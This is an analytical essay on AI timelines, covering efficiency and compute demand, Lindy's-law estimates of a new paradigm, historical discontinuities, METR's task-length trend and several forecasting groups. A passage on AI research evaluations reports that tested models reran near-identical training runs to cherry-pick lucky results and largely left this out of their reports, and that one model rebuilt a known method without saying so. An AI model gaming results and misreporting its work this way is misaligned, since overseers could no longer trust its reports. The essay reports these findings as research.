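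Message passing, a technique that many active inference researchers use to divide up a model, runs inefficiently on current chips because it does little computation for each byte of data it fetches. According to Wang and colleagues, an Nvidia H100 can work at full speed only if it performs about 300 operations for each byte it fetches from memory. To send one message, a program might multiply a 100 × 100 table of numbers by a list of 100, which takes about 20,000 operations. At two bytes per number, it also has to fetch about 20,000 bytes, so it performs about one operation per byte and the chip runs at about 1/300 of its top speed.

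Language models have the same problem when they generate text for one user, and companies solve it by using the same parameters to serve many users at once. An active inference agent could reuse a table in the same way if many parts of its model shared it, for example when it tracks hundreds of identical objects. This is harder if every connection has its own table, or if each message has to wait for the previous one. Very small models avoid the problem because they fit in the chip's own fast memory, but an agent built to rival a language model would not fit.

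Some active inference agents work without message passing. AXIOM simulates its 512 plans in parallel, and Nuijten and de Vries's agent uses ordinary neural networks. The versions closest to existing AI are therefore the easiest to scale up now, while the more distinctive ones might need new chips first.

### Hooker's case that scaling is fading

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker argues that extra compute no longer reliably leads to progress. Small recent models often beat much larger, older ones. Many parameters in a large network are redundant, and scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict useful abilities. She expects more progress from better data, computation at the time of use, and systems that adapt to their users.

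One of her examples is that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperforms Falcon, an older model with 180 billion parameters. The two models differ much less in compute than in size, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the usual approximation, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, roughly five times as much. The larger Llama 3 models were also better than the small one. The example shows that methods and data had improved, which shifts the curve, but it doesn't show that the curve had become flatter.

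The Olmo results are a more direct test. Merrill and colleagues fitted their scaling law to models with up to about a billion parameters and used it to predict the loss of a 32-billion-parameter transformer, trained with roughly a thousand times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. They predicted 2.05, and the actual loss was 2.02. Returns to pretraining diminish, as the law implies, but here they diminished slightly less than predicted. Hooker's point about abilities is harder to answer, since loss can keep falling as predicted while each further reduction becomes less useful.

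### Efficiency and the demand for compute

A more efficient method would not necessarily lower spending on chips. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that better steam engines had made coal power cheaper, people had found more uses for it, and Britain was burning more coal than before.

A better method could replace scaling or be scaled up itself, depending partly on the slope of the scaling curve. Suppose a model's value to its developer rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles. We can write this value as v ln(mC), where C is training compute, m is the method's efficiency and v measures how much scale is worth. One more unit of compute then adds v/C, which does not depend on m. A developer who pays p per unit will therefore stop at C = v/p, however efficient the method is. If a new method needs only a tenth of the compute at every size, spending stays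 the same and the model is better. A steeper curve raises v, so developers spend more.

The effect of a better method on spending depends on how much customers value additional ability. If they already had all the ability they wanted, developers would use the method's savings to cut costs. If a slightly better model could suddenly do a whole job without supervision, even a method that only shifts the scaling curve could raise spending.

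So far, efficiency and spending have grown together. For example, Kimi K3's developers made training nearly 2.5 times as efficient, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, and used the new design in the largest open model yet. Kimi (2026) announced the model as part of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier". This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the spending, since investors had other reasons to be enthusiastic. But Patel and Han suggest a direct link, because much of the work on model design removed instabilities and memory shortages that had made larger training runs impossible.

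Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which algorithmic improvements raise ability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Companies would then need new data centres to benefit from a sudden leap in algorithms, so they would have a strong reason to build them.

Most rivals to language models also look likely to add to demand for compute. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

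Byrnes's brain-like AI is the hardest case for this view. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls today's curves of compute against performance "just irrelevant" to it, since he expects one gaming card to be enough for training. Companies would then have little reason to pay for enormous training runs, but each working copy would still need a chip. If a copy on an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour could do work worth $20 an hour, companies would rent more chips until the price of chips rose or the price of the work fell. Total demand for compute could therefore rise sharply even as forecasters became unable to predict much about a system's abilities from the size of its training run.

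## How soon could a new paradigm arrive and take over?

A better method will upset a forecast only if it arrives within the period the forecast covers. Scott Alexander makes a simple estimate that there is a one-in-four chance of a new paradigm within three to five years. He bases it on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more.

### Alexander's calculation

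Suppose that changes of a certain size come at irregular intervals, and that we are at a random point in one of these intervals. The last change came T years ago. The next one will come within t years if more than T/(t + T) of the interval has already passed. Every fraction is equally likely, so the probability is

P = 1 − T/(t + T) = t/(t + T)

The transformer appeared nine years ago. For the next change of similar size to come within three years, at least three quarters of the interval between the two must already have passed, which has a probability of 25%. The table applies the formula to four dates from Alexander's list of landmarks on Astral Codex Ten, though he uses only the middle two.

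| Last change of similar size | T | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 8% | 14% |

The estimate depends mostly on which past change we compare a new paradigm to. The transformer kept next-token prediction and gradient descent, so a new learning rule or objective would be a change closer in size to the shift to deep learning. That comparison gives about a one in four chance of a new paradigm within five years. The chance rises to nearly three in four if the next change only needs to be as big as the introduction of reasoning models.

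Using only the latest event also discards information. Alexander's list has two changes since 1967 at least as big as the transformer: deep learning and the transformer itself. If such changes came at a constant rate of two in 59 years, the chance of another within three years would be about 10%, not 25%. But few people worked on neural networks for much of that time, so those decades may be a poor guide to the field today.

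We may not be at a random point in the interval either. People are asking about the next paradigm because the transformer set off a boom. If such questions tend to come up soon after a big change, the formula will give too early a date for the next change.

Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than his estimate, because the number of AI researchers is growing very fast and AI will soon add to their work. We can allow for this by counting research effort instead of years. If the field does as much research in the next three years as it did in the last nine, the formula gives a 50% chance instead of 25%. Research effort would have to grow by roughly 22% a year for that to happen.

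The adjustment assumes that ideas are no harder to find than before. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that continuing to double chip density at the same rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Alexander says that in science generally, growth in the number of researchers usually cancels out the growing difficulty, so advances keep coming at about the same intervals. If that holds for AI, the unadjusted formula is the better guide. In addition, most of the new researchers are improving language models, which may do little to produce a rival paradigm.

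Finally, the next big change may not be the one AI needs. If there is an even chance that it is, the 25% probability falls to about 13%. A critic who thinks AI needs both a new learning rule and a good way to plan would put it lower still.

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Steven Byrnes argues that AI looks very different from 10 or 20 years ago, and that another 10 or 20 years is more than enough to invent, refine and scale up techniques that don't exist yet. His view roughly matches the formula, which with T = 16 puts the chance at 38% within 10 years and 56% within 20. Neither his argument nor the formula justifies much confidence that a new paradigm is decades away, or that one is about to appear.

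### From invention to large-scale use

Alexander starts counting when researchers publish an idea. Other researchers then have to recognise its importance, and somebody has to build it at full scale. The table gives approximate dates for four past changes.

| Change | Invention | Wide recognition | Large-scale use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (calculating how much each parameter contributed to the error) | 1970, in Seppo Linnainmaa's thesis | 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used it to train neural networks | Mid-1990s, in machines that read cheques for banks | About 25 years |
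| Deep learning | 2006, when Hinton and colleagues trained networks with many layers | 2012, with AlexNet | 2016, when Google Translate began switching to neural networks | 10 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2018, with Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-1 | 2022, with ChatGPT | 5 years |
| Reasoning models | 2022, when researchers had models write out steps and trained them on their own successful reasoning | 2024, with o1-preview | 2025, when most leading developers offered them | 3 years |

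Other choices of date would change the totals. For example, backpropagation did not take over AI until about 2012, and using that date would make its lag 42 years. Even the transformer had forerunners. Lynskey's *The Transformer Paper* traces its central mechanism to papers from 2016 and earlier.

The lags have become much shorter, but this is partly because the later changes were smaller. For example, developers added reasoning training to models they already had. The table also leaves out ideas that haven't succeeded yet. If somebody published the right learning rule in 2015 and it takes 25 years to be widely adopted, it won't appear in the table until 2040.

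Each of these ideas except the transformer existed for at least two years before most of the field saw its importance. A paradigm that takes over by 2030 has therefore quite possibly been published already, perhaps as one of the rival approaches that now work only on small problems. If so, the forecast depends on how long people take to recognise it.

Alexander expects the last stage to be quick because laboratories already have the computers. Mantell and Stewart report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, so a method that ran well on existing chips would have plenty of hardware. A method that needed new chips or large amounts of robot data would have to wait for them.

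Large laboratories also have reasons to be slow to switch. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in a podcast interview with Potts (2022) that developers of very large models avoid major changes, even when a better design may exist, because they have to plan years ahead, gather the computing power and build the systems.

A method invented at the end of 2029 would be in wide use by about the end of 2032 if recognition and scaling together took as long as they did for reasoning models, or by about the end of 2034 if they took as long as they did for the transformer.

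### How often progress jumps

A new method can take over without causing a sudden jump in performance. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

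Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of at least ten years. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump of at least a hundred years that was also clearly outside the earlier trend. The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 32% is an upper bound for technology in general. A trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, averaged over the whole period they studied.

A smaller count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that about four of the 50, or 8%, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and suspects that even this is too high.

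Ten events caused all the large, clear jumps that AI Impacts found. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks for their causes:

- **New physics.** In about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.
- **A threshold.** Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. When one managed it without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner.
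- **Unusual demand.** Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles high, compared with about one mile for the previous known record. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians, and engineers could perhaps have built it earlier if anyone had wanted it.

A threshold seems the most relevant cause of a sudden jump in AI. A learning method could improve for years without attracting attention because it remained worse than language models at everything customers pay for, and then seem to arrive suddenly when it overtook them. Grace notes that people who watched rockets improve could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles caused. Forecasters could similarly track how fast rival methods are improving, even while they are behind.

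AI's history contains few large jumps. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, although it had only two earlier years of results to define the trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that the default chance of a large jump is quite low. It reviews arguments that AGI will be an exception and finds them uncompelling, "but not decisively so". This counts against Byrnes's prediction that a small group will go from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two years.

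The AI Impacts evidence is less reassuring about smaller surprises. Training compute grows 5× a year, so a ten-year jump would equal a nearly ten-million-fold increase in compute. On some tests, reasoning models brought a gain worth roughly 10× more pretraining, or only about 1.4 years of compute growth. AI Impacts would not have counted a jump of that size, but it matters a great deal to someone forecasting AGI within five years.

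New methods also change the rate of progress more often than the record of jumps suggests. After researchers discovered a new class of superconductors in 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards.

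### A wager on the transformer

Rush has a public wager with another computer scientist, Jonathan Frankle, on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle said yes and Rush said no. The wager's code repository, *transformers-bet* (srush, 2022), dates from March 2022. This wording of the proposition comes from Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that follows the wager.

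Rush was interested in S4, an early state-space model, and told Potts he wanted to believe a researcher with a small budget could still find something radically new. But he also said, only seven months into the wager, "I think I'm going to lose this bet."

With less than a month to go, he probably will. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) gave the transformer a 98% chance on a similar question. The Manifold market was at 64% in April 2026, perhaps because its participants were less sure how to apply the words "Transformer-like". One participant reports Rush's view that a mixture of experts counts if the experts are transformers, but the proposition doesn't mention hybrids.

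No design without attention is close to leading the field. The main doubt about whether transformers still lead now comes from hybrids, which combine full attention with other mechanisms. Li and Merrill (2026) note that hybrids can outperform pure transformers, and Kimi K3 uses full attention in only about a quarter of its layers. If the best closed models have a similar design, whether transformers still lead will depend on how much attention a model needs to count as one.

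The wager is also a small test of Lindy's law. In March 2022 the transformer was just under five years old, and the wager had just under five years to run. Lindy's law would have given about an even chance that a change as big as the transformer would arrive in that time. Nothing as big has replaced it, but missing one prediction made at even odds is only weak evidence against the law. Reasoning models have arrived since then, but they don't count towards the wager because they are transformers. A win for Frankle would show that an architecture can last for nearly a decade while developers change how they train it.

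### Whether AI could find the next paradigm

Progress could be faster than all these estimates if AI starts inventing learning methods itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says Claude can now handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Three experiments from 2026 suggest that this was about as far as AI had got by that summer.

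AI does best when it has a metric to improve. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models tried to reduce the steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss. The baseline was 3,290 steps, and the best claimed human result was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best model result as 2,726, by Claude Fable 5, which closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human result. But the leading models mostly used known techniques and didn't invent fundamentally new ones.

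*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, designed by Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose a method too recent for the tested models to have seen in training, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. They had to find a method that worked as well as SDPO, but it didn't have to be SDPO itself.

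| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing training steps (share of the gap to the human record) | 82% | 36% |
| Inventing a training method (share of SDPO's gain) | 2% | 15% |

Owen and Bye lowered Sol's score from 35% to 15% because its method made training much slower, and even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable's 2% amounts to no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and picked out lucky results, and Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their reports, the models barely mentioned this or left it out.

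Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they could no longer take the same test. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, but it fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. These models evidently had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

However, the test covers only one method, SDPO, which human researchers invented and Epoch AI chose after it had succeeded. Most human researchers with the same resources would also fail to invent something as good. A laboratory can also run many more attempts. If each had a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. They would use 900,000 GPU-hours, costing about $2.5 million at October's H100 rental price. But the laboratory would then have to pick out the real discovery from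 300 reports, many of them misleading.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each, $3,000 of model use and time on GPUs. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as they would for a leading conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

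The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors'. But they dropped those hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

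Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. The models tested are already out of date, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their test than those of a year earlier would have. AI's mathematical discoveries also show that it can find important new ideas when a computer can check them.

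A learning method is harder to check than a proof, because a method that improves faster with scale may show no advantage in small experiments. An AI that searches for the best small-scale result would tend to find improvements to the present approach and discard a replacement for it. To find a new paradigm, it would have to keep working on a promising idea after poor early results, but both agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours.

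## How a change of paradigm would alter forecasts

A better learning method could bring a forecast date forward, speed up later progress, or end a period of stagnation. It could also break the link that the forecast depends on between computing power and ability.

### A one-off gain

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and some ability should appear once it has grown by a factor of M. The wait is ln M / ln g years. If a new method gets the same results with 1/k of the compute, effective compute only has to grow by M/k, so the date moves forward by

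ln k / ln g years

If compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, then g = 12, and a hundredfold gain saves 4.61/2.48, or about 1.9, years. The table gives the time saved for three growth rates. The lowest applies if spending on training has stopped growing, so that only better chips (1.5× a year) and better algorithms (3×) contribute. The highest is based on Epoch AI's central estimates.

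| Gain in efficiency (k) | g = 4.5 | g = 12 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 100× | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000× | 4.6 years | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |

At present growth rates, even an enormous gain from a new paradigm would save only a few years, because scaling would soon have produced the same improvement. The same discovery would save more time if it came after spending had levelled off.

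A new method can't speed up progress before it exists. If a forecaster expects AGI at the end of 2032 and a method with a hundredfold gain arrives at the end of 2031, the method can make AGI arrive at most one year earlier, even if the formula gives a larger number.

### Steeper curves, stalls and cheap methods

A method with a steeper scaling curve changes the speed of progress as well as the starting point. Suppose the old method's error halves with every 10,000-fold increase in compute and the new one's with every 1,000-fold increase. Each year's 4× growth in compute has the same effect as 6.3× growth under the old method, and g rises from 12 to 19. A milestone that needs a million times today's effective compute arrives 0.9 years sooner, about the same as with a one-off tenfold gain. A milestone that needs a trillion times today's effective compute arrives 1.7 years sooner, while the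 one-off gain still saves 0.9 years.

If progress under the current paradigm stalls, AGI is delayed while researchers find a successor and scale it up. Suppose AGI was forecast for the end of 2031, but progress stops at the end of 2028. A successor appears two years later and takes another two years to match the old method. If progress then resumes at its old rate, as Scott Alexander expects, AGI arrives at the end of 2035, four years late. But laboratories may have kept buying chips during the stall. If the new method could use all of those chips at once, laboratories might make up the lost growth immediately, and AGI could arrive at the end of 2032, one year late.

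The formula can't forecast when a method will arrive if it needs no more compute than laboratories already have, which might be true of a brain-like algorithm. The arrival date then depends only on when somebody discovers the method. If the chance of that is 4% a year, there is an 18% chance within five years and a 50% chance within 17. Building more data centres wouldn't change those odds unless the extra computers helped with the search.

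### A mixed forecast

Since nobody knows which of these cases we are in, a forecast should give some weight to each. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability of AGI by the end of 2031 and makes three estimates:

- The present approach has a 50% chance of being enough.
- If it is enough, it has a 60% chance of producing AGI by the end of 2031.
- If it isn't, a successor must appear by the end of 2029 to leave two years for scaling. The chance of that is 25%, which is what Lindy's law gives for a change as big as the transformer.

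The total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.425, or 42.5%. The table shows what happens when one estimate changes by 25 percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Estimate | Central value | Total if 25 points lower | Total if 25 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present approach is enough | 50% | 34% | 51% |
| AGI by 2031 if it is enough | 60% | 30% | 55% |
| A successor appears in time if it isn't | 25% | 30% | 55% |

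The estimate of whether the present approach is enough has the smallest effect on the forecast, although people argue about it most. AGI could arrive either way, with a 60% chance if the approach is enough and a 25% chance if it isn't, so changing the estimate only shifts weight between those two chances. If laboratories could find and adopt a successor fast enough to make both chances 60%, the estimate wouldn't affect the forecast at all.

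The 25% estimate is the hardest to defend. If the missing idea is only as big as reasoning models were, Lindy's law gives 60% instead, and the total rises to 60%. If it has to be as big as deep learning, the law gives 16%, and the total falls to 38%. If there is an even chance that the next big idea is the wrong one, the total falls to 36%.

The total also depends on how long scaling takes. If it took one year, a successor could appear as late as 2030, and the total would be 45%. If it took five years, as it did between the transformer and ChatGPT, the successor would have to exist already.

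The estimates also depend on one another. Language models that fell just short of AGI could still help researchers find a successor, which would make the 25% too low.

### Why doubt should widen a forecast

People who doubt the present approach usually forecast a later date. In most cases, their doubt should also make them take earlier dates more seriously, because the method that replaces language models could be much more efficient.

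Suppose a forecast based on scaling gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between the start of 2029 and the start of 2033, with the dates following a bell curve centered on the start of 2031. Suppose there is also a 25% chance of a hundredfold gain that brings every date forward by 1.9 years, and a 25% chance of a stall that delays every date by five years. The median then moves only two months later, but the 80% interval doubles from four years to eight, running from about May 2028 to about May 2036.

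Most of the extra width is on the late side, because AGI can be delayed indefinitely but can't arrive before today. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives another reason in a reply to a reader: the numbers of chips and researchers are likely to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the same uncertainty over a longer period. Someone who already expects AGI next year has almost no room for an earlier date, so for them doubt about the paradigm does mean expecting AGI later.

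### What happened to biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, published in 2020, were the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP, and her highest was the computation all nervous systems performed over evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, then calculated when a developer could afford each amount. Her median date was around 2050.

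This framework accounts for new paradigms by covering a wide range of compute requirements. A learning method could be anywhere from nearly as efficient as a brain to almost as wasteful as evolution, and Cotra didn't have to predict which method would succeed. If effective compute grew 12× a year, it would take about 16 years to cross the whole range. But she largely assumed that researchers would have a suitable method by the time they could afford to run it, so the framework gives little weight to a long delay caused by a missing idea.

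Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with recognising the importance of scaling and predicting the AI boom. Her dates were too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Over a decade, halving every two and a half years gives a 16-fold gain, compared with about 33,000-fold if the halving time is eight months, as Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models.

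Cotra could not have foreseen the pace of algorithmic progress from the evidence available in 2020. The only study of it at the time found that the compute needed for image classifiers halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, but even the study's figure would have given only a 180-fold gain over a decade. She moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

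### METR's task-length trend

Cotra now works at METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too cautious.

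According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. For each model, METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

METR's latest update came out on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months. Going from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings. At the latest rate, AI would be able to complete year-long tasks around July 2028. At the rate METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months, it would reach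 that point around March 2030.

The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size moves a projected date by only about four months, because the lengths double so quickly.

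The difference between benchmarks and real work is larger. Naam estimates that the benchmark lengths are 33 times those of real tasks at OpenAI, which would delay the date by 18 months if the ratio stayed the same. But he finds that the ratio is growing, so the delay would be longer.

There are also reasons to doubt that each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30, so a model's time horizon could rise from two minutes to 30 with little real improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. METR also has little data on the longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that, as of January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of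 the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

METR's chart plots results against each model's release date, regardless of how the model was built. Reasoning models are therefore already in the trend and probably helped steepen it. Extending the line assumes that new methods will keep arriving often enough, and working well enough, to maintain the recent pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. The November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet.

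METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. That is a good reason not to guess where the curve will flatten, but it doesn't make a stall unlikely, because a trend fitted to past models can't show a stall until one has begun.

### The AI Futures Project

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to 75% in July.

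The group also has a mathematical model, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised in August. Its main milestone is an automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group estimates the multiple by which AI already speeds up programmers, subtracts one to get the extra speed, and assumes that this extra doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, that the extra was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The extra must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, putting the automated coder in May 2028.

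The full model adds the growth of compute and AI's effect on its own development, but it has no variable for a new paradigm. The forecasters allow for one only when they adjust the model's results by judgement. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown limitations and possible shortages of data. Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. If an inadequate paradigm ruled out an automated coder before 2030, a 14% chance that the present paradigm is inadequate would explain the whole of the first reduction. Halstead was also allowing for other problems, so he seems to put that chance below 14%.

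The model relies on effective compute, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that treating training compute "as a single scalar that determines capability seems increasingly fraught". A new learning method would make this problem much worse.

The group's forecast timelines became much shorter in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

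Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI progress was therefore 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They now think that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The table shows the dates that four of their methods gave for the superhuman researcher.

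| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7× estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all extend recent trends, mostly from evidence about one company. None includes a chance that AI's research judgement will stop improving until someone has a new idea. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Still, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up the search for new methods, which would raise the 25% in the mixed forecast as well as the 60%.

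### Epoch AI's projections

Epoch AI has mostly projected the inputs to AI and its scores on benchmarks. In September 2025 it published *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Epoch projected that if trends continued, the largest training runs in 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP. It expected AI by then to write complicated scientific software from a description and help mathematicians formalise proof sketches. AI found and formalised proofs of major open problems in 2026, so Epoch had greatly underestimated progress in mathematics.

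In this projection, Epoch AI considered a new paradigm as a possible reason for compute to grow more slowly, if developers switched to more efficient algorithms. It answered that algorithms already improve alongside compute, that it saw no particular reason to expect a sudden acceleration, and that better algorithms might encourage developers to use even more compute. That is a reasonable forecast of spending on chips, but it is less useful for predicting what AI will be able to do, because a better method could make a system trained with 10^29 FLOP much more capable.

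### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society for AI researchers, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in March 2025. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The survey shows that many researchers doubted the approach, but 76% is the share of respondents who had doubts, not the probability that scaling will fail. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. Reasoning models were only about six months old when the survey came out, and some respondents may have had only pretraining in mind. The answer also doesn't imply a date, since someone who thinks scaling won't work can still expect a successor soon.

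In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). These dates are about 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's for a similar milestone. A median date doesn't show how much of the expected wait comes from doubts about the present approach.

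Forecasters of this kind have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress on questions with measurable answers. Todd (2026) reviewed predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own as a member of the institute's panel, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
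| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

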